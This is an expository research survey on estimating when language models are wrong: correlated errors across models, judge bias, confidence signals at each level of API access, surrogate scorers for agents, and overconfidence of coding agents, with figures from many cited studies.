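When a model tends to accept its own mistakes, another company's model may accept them too, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

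*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. The researchers therefore calculated (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 for models whose mistakes are unrelated. When they compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

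Some of this similarity may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. But models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

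Overlap can be much smaller for a particular pair of models. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were ones that Llama 3.1 70B also made consistently. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, because Llama may have answered many of the questions Qwen missed correctly. Two models can also more easily pick the same wrong option from three than write the same wrong answer without options to choose from.

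### How much a different model helps

A second model can help in two ways, by making fewer mistakes and by making different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated these effects. They had pairs of models judge fixed claims that neither had written, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both accepted. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

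false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 30% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, they both accept 9% of the false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 16.6%, and at 0.26 they both accept 14.5%. If the second model's error rate were halved to 15% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, they would both accept 10.4%.

The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but with another kind of probe it was slightly higher across families than within them. Using probes instead of the models' written verdicts lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the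 probes were more accurate. Choosing an accurate judge may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different company.

Adding more models has diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors on the main dataset was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes by a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

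Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17 problems. But if the models gave different wrong answers, a system could still have used their disagreement as a signal to abstain.

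A partly independent check is still often better than none. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement among models from different families to choose among several answers from one model. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the answering model, this method beat a single-model verifier on all seven benchmarks. It also beat self-consistency by 20.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro.

### What a record of failures can teach

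An assessor that uses only the question does not form its own answer, so it cannot repeat the target model's mistaken one, and it can give the question a low score however confident the model is. It could also flag questions that every model gets wrong, where checking with a second model might only make a wrong answer look more reliable.

Labels can help to reveal shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on claims that two models had both accepted, with labels showing which claims were false. The detector used the models' activations, so it was not an assessor in the narrow sense. It ranked the shared errors with an AUROC of 0.82 on datasets like those in its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. *Too Consistent to Detect* also reports that a trained probe detected self-consistent errors better when it could use a second model's activations as well. (A surrogate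 scorer can have a similar advantage on confident mistakes.)

A trained predictor can still learn shared errors from its labels. Many developers use a language model to grade answers, and Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark shared mistakes as right. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B to be right, but 67% of those from the more accurate Llama 3.1 70B.

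Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes and the judge shares 60 of them. An assessor trained on the judge's labels would learn from 140 mistakes labeled as failures and 60 labeled as successes, so it would be overconfident on the questions both models got wrong. Grading against reliable reference answers, as Jin and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem because the judge does not have to work out the answer itself.

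An assessor can miss a kind of failure that its training data leaves out, even if the labels are accurate. An assessor trained only on ordinary trivia would have no examples of the false-premise questions that the Apple model handled badly. It might give them high scores because they look like easy questions.

Other failures may not be predictable from the question's wording. Chen trained predictors on question text to choose which of 15 models should answer each question. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy 4.4 percentage points above that of the best single model, but the predictors achieved almost none of this gain. The text apparently contained little information about which model would be right when strong models disagreed. An assessor may therefore be better at detecting questions that are hard for every model than at detecting mistakes caused by a gap in one model's knowledge.

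A predictor that reads the answer can catch some of these mistakes by using its own knowledge, as Xiao and colleagues' general predictor did. But if the predictor is also a language model, it may have learned the same falsehoods as the target model, and training on past failures will correct only those that the training labels reveal.

None of these studies measures how often a question-only assessor accepts a model's most confident wrong answers. Researchers could test this directly by collecting answers with stated confidence above 90%, setting the assessor's cut-off to accept most of the correct ones, and counting how many of the wrong ones it also accepts.

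## What each level of access to the model allows

A company that wants to catch a model's confident mistakes can use only the signals that the model's provider makes available. This limits self-assessment much more than it limits outside predictors. An assessor needs the question, and a verifier or surrogate scorer needs the question and the answer, so all three work with a model that returns only text.

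| Access to the target model | Self-assessment it adds | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence | A few words |
| Text only | Self-consistency | Several more full answers |
| Text only | Follow-up questions | 50 or more short replies |
| Token probabilities | Probability of the answer | None |
| Token probabilities | P(True) | One short query |
| Activations and weights | Activation probe, P(IK) | Very little after training |

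Follow-up questions, probes and P(IK) also require correctness labels. An outside predictor requires one run of a second model, or much less computation if it is a small classifier that uses the question's text. Access to activations also allows another kind of outside predictor, a separate detector that combines the target model's activations with another model's, which Gorbett and colleagues used to find shared errors.

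### What providers offer

Anyone who runs an open model such as Qwen, Llama or Gemma on their own hardware has all three levels of access. Closed models offer less access, and newer closed models often offer less than older ones.

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, 2025), but its newer models don't return them. J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply said this was intended for all 3.X models but didn't mention Gemini 4.

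The access OpenAI gives developers depends on the model and its settings. The company's API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that newer reasoning models may not support every option. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error that developers can expect from the GPT-5 series, which says token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another post, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

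There are exceptions. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got token probabilities from GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, though not when the answer had to follow a fixed format. But probabilities from a model with its reasoning off may be a poor guide to the answers it gives after long reasoning. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from the older GPT-4.1 nano. These posts cover models up to the GPT-5 series, so developers who use GPT-6 need to test it themselves.

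The evidence for Anthropic is indirect. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) treats Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as text-only models.

Activations are harder still to get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even the outside experts who test new models for dangerous capabilities often see only text. Providers have security reasons for limiting access. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out a model's internal dimensions, and deeper access makes the model easier to copy or steal. Charnock and colleagues suggest that providers let evaluators run some analyses through a controlled interface, without giving them the weights. Providers could do something similar for customers by running a probe and returning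 only its score.

### Text only: asking again

Stated confidence, the model's own rating of its answer, is the easiest signal to obtain, and the trivia results of Meyer and colleagues show that it can work very well. Its main weakness is that many answers get the same number. Self-consistency instead puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in word choice, and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence. If four of five answers are "Oslo", the confidence is 0.8.

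Longer answers can mean the same thing in different words, so a variant called semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. It then computes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The result is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups.

Asking different questions can provide more information than repeating the same one. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked the model about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. The researchers recorded the probability of "yes" for each question and trained a linear classifier to predict from these probabilities whether the answer was correct. Even a false reply to "Are your responses free from bias?" can help the classifier if "yes" is slightly more probable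 when the model's original answer is right.

For GPT-4o mini, this method had an AUROC of 0.732 on school mathematics and 0.792 on programming problems. Semantic entropy scored 0.555 and 0.560, and asking one question about confidence after the answer scored 0.547 and 0.522. Part of the lead may come from the correctness labels, which semantic entropy doesn't use.

The classifier also transferred between two sets of factual questions for Llama 3 70B, but its advantage depended on which set it was trained on. After training on SQuAD, it scored 0.896 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, while self-consistency scored 0.833. After training on Natural Questions, it scored 0.793 on SQuAD, while the single confidence question scored 0.782, so the classifier's other questions added almost nothing.

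Sam and colleagues often got better results from follow-up questions than from a classifier trained on activations. This is probably because the questions give a classifier about 50 inputs rather than thousands, so it needs fewer labels. The result doesn't mean that activations contain less information, since anyone with access to them could ask the same questions.

The method works best with token probabilities, but a text-only user can estimate each probability by asking the question repeatedly and counting the yeses. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. Asking 50 questions ten times each takes 500 short replies per answer, which is expensive even if the user saves time by sending the requests in parallel.

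Classifiers trained on follow-up replies could also tell models of different sizes apart, often almost perfectly. A company that depends on a provider could use such a classifier to check whether the provider had quietly substituted a smaller model. A substitution would make the company's old correctness labels unreliable.

### Text only: following the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, an outside system can measure how close that text comes to each possible answer. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiple-choice questions without the options and collected four written solutions to each. They cut each solution into overlapping 30-word passages and used an embedding model to turn the passages and the hidden options into lists of numbers. For each option, they averaged the distance from the next-to-last passage across the four solutions,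 and they picked the option with the smallest average.

The confidence in the closest option is its value of exp(βD), where D is the option's distance, divided by the sum of exp(βD) for all the options. The researchers fitted β to questions with known answers and got about −25 for Gemini. If the four distances are 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, the confidence in the closest option is 0.69.

They used the next-to-last passage because the last one often just states the answer. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, using the last passage reversed the relation, so closer options were less likely to be right.

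On medical exam questions, this measure combined with several measures of agreement scored 0.827 for Gemini and 0.759 for Claude, while self-consistency with ten samples scored 0.643 and 0.712. On GPQA, with four samples for each method, the two were about even. The combined measure scored 0.701 for Gemini and 0.727 for Claude, and self-consistency scored 0.690 and 0.747. The score predicts whether the closest option is right, but that option is not always the answer the model gave. When the researchers instead scored the answer chosen by majority vote, the distances predicted correctness better than the vote share did, by a median of 0.060.

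The main result comes from combining self-consistency with stated confidence and a third signal, coverage. With four samples, the combination had a median AUROC of 0.78 over six pairs of model and benchmark, compared with 0.71 for self-consistency alone with eight samples. The combination cost 1.1 cents per medical question with Gemini and 2.9 cents with Claude, while ten ordinary samples cost 2.0 and 6.1 cents.

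However, the 0.78 is a poor guide to real use because the coverage signal requires a reference answer, which nobody has for a new question. To measure coverage, a second model proposes possible answers and a judge checks whether any of them matches the reference answer. In a larger test with 18 settings, the median was also 0.78 with all three signals, but 0.69 without coverage. The reasoning measure alone, which in this test included agreement between samples, scored 0.66. Stated confidence added information beyond the other two signals in only six of the 18 settings.

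### What token probabilities and activations add

Token probabilities can show uncertainty when repeated answers agree, and repeated answers can differ even when token probabilities are high. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether they vary between samples and whether the model gives their tokens a high probability. Each combination suggests which signals could catch the error.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer every time |
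|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Self-consistency, outside judge | Outside judge only |
| Low token probability | All three | Token probabilities, outside judge |

Much of this table is true by definition, since token probabilities can't flag an error that has a high probability. Chauhan measured where real errors fall, using Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For questions about obscure subjects, the largest group of answers varied and had low probability, so any of the signals could have flagged them. For questions with no answer, 62% to 72% of the replies were repeated and had high probability.

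On ordinary trivia, token probabilities added little. For GPT-4o, the best method based on them scored 0.675, the best based on repeated answers 0.653, and the best outside judge 0.651. For Gemini, on questions about people and things of varying fame, repeated answers did better than token probabilities, at 0.787 compared with 0.686. Chauhan chose the best method of each type using the test questions themselves, so all these figures are somewhat inflated. The main benefit of token probabilities here was that they took less computation, since they come with the first answer and self-consistency needed five answers.

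Activations have a clearer advantage before the model answers. At that stage, the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted correctness much better than the model's stated confidence did. Results from Stacey and colleagues suggest that once the model has answered, token probabilities are often a safer choice than activations on unfamiliar questions.

### Surrogate scorers: borrowing another model's probabilities

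If a provider hides its model's token probabilities, a user can use a different model's probabilities instead. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried this when GPT-4 returned only text. They gave the same questions to Llama 2 70B, an open and weaker model, and used its probability for its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer. Llama 2 was not given GPT-4's answer, so its probability mainly measured how hard the question was. The method worked because the two models tended to get the same questions wrong.

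Each percentage here is the average accuracy among accepted answers over all levels of coverage, not an AUROC. Accepting GPT-4's answers in random order would give its overall accuracy, 73.5%. Accepting them in order of GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, Llama 2's probabilities gave 82.1%, and a weighted average of the two gave 83.4%. The best combination tested, which also used repeated samples from GPT-4, reached 84.6%. GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.650, and the best combination had 0.741.

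*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) applied the idea to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, querying databases or running code. Before or while an action runs, a small open model scores it, using the same request and tool descriptions the agent sees. The scorer needs no training and no access to the agent's internals. Most tests used Qwen3-32B as the scorer and two anonymous models from one closed frontier family as agents. The researchers also tested three agents from other families to see whether the results held more widely. They graded actions by running them or comparing them with known answers.

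The scorer can judge an action in several ways. The simplest is to answer yes or no to whether the action is correct. This is P(True) with a different model as the judge.

Another method measures the probability the scorer assigns to the values in the action, such as an order number or an amount. Common values are probable whatever the user asked for, so a refined version takes the value's log-probability with the request and subtracts its log-probability without the request. Suppose an agent refunds order 4471 in US dollars. If "USD" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the request, it scores 0. If "4471" has a probability of 0.8 with the request and 0.0001 without it, it scores ln(0.8 / 0.0001) ≈ 9, which is strong evidence that the number came from the request.

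The scorer can also compare the chosen tool with alternatives. The best measure depends on the kind of mistake, as these AUROCs for one closed frontier agent show.

| Task | Scorer's verdict | Probability of the values | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating apps through code | 0.894 | – | 0.788 |
| Ordinary tool calls | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.703 |
| Nested tool calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
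| Tool calls with a required value missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |
| Tool calls with the right tool missing | 0.592 | – | 0.624 |

When the right tool was missing, comparing the chosen tool with four alternatives raised the score to 0.681. For value probabilities, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen scorer did as well as the 32-billion one, but the larger model usually gave better verdicts.

On hard programming problems, the scorer's verdict predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that code is easier to judge than to write. But the test had only 139 solutions, and because the scorer was a large open model, the result is little evidence of what a small one can do.

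### Why resampling fails for some agents

Some agents repeat themselves too much for self-consistency to work well, though it would otherwise be the natural alternative when only an agent's text is available. When Zhao and colleagues sampled five calls from each of two closed frontier models, 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical.

Suppose 20% of an agent's calls are wrong, and its samples disagree on 5% of all calls, every one of them wrong. Self-consistency then ranks a quarter of the wrong calls below all the right ones, and the other three quarters tie with the right ones. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is only 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

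The measured scores for the two agents were between 0.57 and 0.62. The scorer's value probabilities scored 0.72 to 0.77. They required one run of a smaller model instead of five calls to an expensive one. A 14-billion-parameter scorer typically took 123 to 159 milliseconds per call on one graphics processor, though the company must pay to host it.

### Where the surrogate does not win

Two agents from another family gave more varied samples, and self-consistency scored 0.76 to 0.81 for them. No surrogate measure or combination clearly beat that. On ordinary tool calls, the verdict tied with the stated confidence of the three agents outside the first family. It also tied on database queries, where the large scorer reached 0.733 and the agent itself 0.715.

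A surrogate scores an agent's action using only the text it is given, so it cannot detect an error that depends on a fact missing from both the request and the tool descriptions. It also cannot detect that the agent left out a step, because there is no action to score.

When the right call needs an unusual value, the scorer may assign a higher probability to a common but wrong one, so a higher value probability can indicate a wrong call. Zhao and colleagues therefore use some labelled examples to check, for each kind of task, whether higher probabilities indicate right or wrong calls. Using the scorer safely requires these correctness labels even though the scorer needs no training.

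In another experiment, an agent saw the score after each step. On tasks that required shell commands, its success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, while showing it random numbers instead raised the rate only to 44.0%. On the app tasks, the scores raised the rate from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers did almost as well, at 72.7%, so that gain is not good evidence for the scorer. The app tasks usually produced an error message when a step failed, so the agent already had the information it needed.

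### Separating access from the predictor

Switching from an agent's stated confidence to a surrogate's probabilities changes both the model that makes the estimate and the kind of signal it provides. To separate these changes, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge the same actions in two ways, by writing a number from 0 to 100 and by the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no." The results of Shrivastava and colleagues allow a similar comparison for Llama 2.

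| Change | What differs | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's stated confidence → its own probabilities | Access | +0.190 |
| Qwen's written score → its own probabilities | Access | +0.09 to +0.18 on five datasets, +0.02 on a sixth |
| GPT-4's stated confidence → Llama 2's probabilities | Access and predictor | +0.007 |
| Frontier agent's stated confidence → Qwen's probabilities | Access and predictor | +0.022 over five datasets |

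Token probabilities helped a lot when the model stayed the same, but most of that gain disappeared when a weaker model's probabilities were compared with a stronger model's stated confidence. The stronger model was probably the better judge, and the weaker one probably made up for this with a finer signal. The margin of 0.022 is uncertain (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043) and excludes the dataset with missing values, where the verdict was close to guessing.

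These results therefore support access to probabilities more strongly than they support outside judges. They are consistent with the findings of Xiao and colleagues, who gave two models the same access and training and found that the model judging itself had little or no advantage. Comparing a frontier model's own token probabilities with a surrogate's would settle the question, but only the provider can do this when the probabilities are hidden.

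### Combining inside and outside signals

The GPT-4 study is still the clearest evidence for combining a model's own confidence with an outside signal. GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.650 and Llama 2's probabilities had 0.657, but a weighted average of the two reached 0.699. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values and gave 0.9 to half of the questions. Llama 2's probabilities could rank the answers that had the same stated confidence. Giving them a weight of 0.1%, enough only to break these ties, raised AUROC to 0.692.

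Adding Llama 2's probabilities helped less when GPT-4's own confidence signal was better. Confidence based on repeated samples from GPT-4 scored 0.719 alone and 0.741 when combined with Llama 2's probabilities. A signal from another model may therefore add less to a current model whose stated confidence already ranks its answers well.

Combining several outside measures can protect against choosing the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues averaged the rankings from the verdict and the value probabilities, after correcting their directions. Across six kinds of task, the average was never more than 0.019 below the best available measure, while either one alone could fall 0.165 or more below it. A learned combination did no better than the simple average. Adding a third measure lowered the score on nested tool calls from 0.655 to 0.625.

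Combining signals doesn't help when they all fail on the same questions. On questions with no answer, the three models Chauhan tested confidently made something up 88% to 93% of the time. P(True) for GPT-4o scored 0.675 on trivia but only 0.331 on these questions, and no weighting of repeated answers, token probabilities and outside judges scored above 0.61 for any model. A probe on Llama 3 8B's last layer also failed, scoring 0.43, but one on an early layer reached 0.63. Chauhan recommends detecting such questions before using any confidence score, then declining them or looking up more information.

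## Predicting success before long reasoning and multi-step tasks

Rejecting a question in advance saves the most computation when an attempt is long. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and an agent may run dozens of commands to fix one software bug. Long attempts are also harder to predict, because success depends on work the model hasn't done yet. Suppose an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish the task 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 98% per step, it will finish only 36.4% of the time, so a one-point error in estimating its per-step reliability shifts the forecast for the whole task by 24 points.

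A reasoning model asked for its confidence may solve the task before it replies, as Moran and Whiting found. To get a forecast made before the attempt, researchers can switch the reasoning off, choose tasks too long to solve in a single reply, or predict success from the model's activations before the reasoning starts.

### Probes and reasoning effort

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt. Their main test used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The model wrote five solutions to each mathematics problem, and the label was whether the most common answer was right. The table gives the probes' AUROCs. AMC is a set of problems from American school competitions.

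| Reasoning effort | Accuracy on MATH | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of these three | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.78 | 0.793 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.842 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.70 | 0.735 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.855 | 0.680 | 0.375 | 0.64 | 0.691 |

The probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe did not get worse on MATH itself. Much of the fall came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The model missed two of them at high effort, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 there depends on how it ranked those two failures. The AMC results, which the average leaves out, are better evidence of a decline because they cover 2,975 test problems.

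Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the average score at high effort from 0.64 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the activations still contain the information about success, but no longer along a single direction. However, the whole gain came from AIME, where the score rose to 0.858. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, so this is very weak evidence that a more flexible probe solves the problem.

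A comparison of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models also suggests that reasoning makes success harder to predict. On MATH, the probe had an AUROC of 0.846 for the one trained for mathematics and 0.739 for the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes tracked these ratings about equally well at every effort level. Their rank correlation with GPT-OSS-20B's own success rate was lower to begin with, and it fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as effort increased. Part of this drop may be because the model solves 84% of the problems at high effort. With only five attempts per problem, many problems probably have the same perfect success rate, leaving few differences for a probe to predict.

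At every effort level, the probes predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did, so they detected more than human difficulty. The length of the model's reasoning was a poorer predictor, because the model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

On programming problems, a much simpler assessor did nearly as well as the probe at predicting whether at least one of five programs would pass the tests. It used only the words in the problem, giving more weight to distinctive ones.

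| Target model | Probe on activations | Words in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The word-based predictor beat the probe for GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of these three models that reasons at length. The probe scored between 0.67 and 0.71 for that model. A stronger assessor, such as one that uses text embeddings, might have closed more of the gap, but the study did not include one in this test.

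### What the forecasts save

The researchers also used the probes to choose which model should solve each problem. The options were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. For each option, the router computed p − λc, where p is the probe's estimate of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. It then picked the option with the highest score.

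On MATH, the router matched the 92.0% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money, getting 92.1% right for $12.56 compared with $40.00 for high effort. Using medium effort on every problem saved about as much without a router, getting 91.4% right for $11.78. Routing with the probes therefore added 0.7 percentage points of accuracy over medium effort for an extra 78 cents. On AIME 2025, the router matched high effort at roughly a third lower cost, and on GSM8K it did about as well as always using the small mathematics model. Perfect predictions would have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44, so better predictions could make the router both more accurate and cheaper.

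### Forecasting whether to take on a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied stated confidence instead. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off reasoning to stop the models from solving the tasks while forecasting.

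Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better.

Recent open models also overestimate their success on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, the average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

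Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row to test whether experience would help. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if it failed. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect forecasts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

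After nine contracts, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious in general, learning to accept about half of the contracts, and made a profit, although it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

The solvable contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved, and the others from 193 tasks that every model had failed. A model could therefore do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for all models, so the experiment is a good test of caution but a poor test of whether a model knows its own particular weaknesses.

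### Rational decisions from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. For nearly all contracts, a model accepted if its estimate was above some cut-off and declined if it was below. The cut-off could depend on how much money the model had made so far.

They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off p, a model with w dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its value function u satisfies

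p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts a contract only when it estimates its chance of success to be above 70%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3·u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. The model acts as if losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good. All the models were risk-averse, which explains why a small drop in confidence could make a model decline many more contracts.

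Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational and that overconfidence caused the losses. The consistent cut-offs support this, but the value functions add little. They count it as a sign of rationality that every model placed a higher value on more money, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0% and 100%. The models also wrote their estimate and decision in the same reply, so a decision may have matched an estimate partly because the model had just written the estimate. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this weakness by measuring confidence and abstention separately.

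### Asking again while the agent works

An agent learns about a task as it works, so its later estimates should be better. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a real bug in a software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after every call and a final time after submitting its work. The researchers could include reasoning models because these tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning.

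All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. Between the first step and the end, only four became significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Their ranking improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. It later fell below its starting level because their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up.

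*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A new copy of the same model made each estimate. Before the attempt, it could read the project's files but not run code. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either with an ordinary prompt or with one telling it to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

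| Model | Tasks solved | Before | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

For all three models, the ranking was better before the attempt than after an ordinary review. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but seeing the work brought no clear gain. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

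Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them equally on good and bad solutions, so rescaling the estimates would have worked just as well. For the other two models, it lowered them more on bad solutions, which is more useful, but this difference was not significant either.

The researchers also had the new copy judge unfinished attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so doubt during the work was useful for at least one model. The Sonnet models instead grew more confident, perhaps because they were judging work they were still doing.

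Results from other tasks are mixed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) covers eight models that control agents acting in an environment. All eight were more accurate when judging a task afterwards than when forecasting it, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

Confidence can also grow during reasoning for reasons unrelated to correctness. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that as Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about mathematics problems with images, the probability it gave to its eventual answer rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Such changes may still contain a pattern that a trained predictor can use. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a predictor that separates right from wrong solutions using only the model's confidence in each token it writes.

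Training can also make confidence updates more useful. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The trained models' confidence rose more during reasoning on questions they got right than on those they got wrong.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A forecast made before the work starts can identify hard tasks. Repeating the forecast during the work is meant to detect whether the current attempt is failing. The usual AUROC does not separate these two abilities, because a monitor can score well just by recognising hard tasks.

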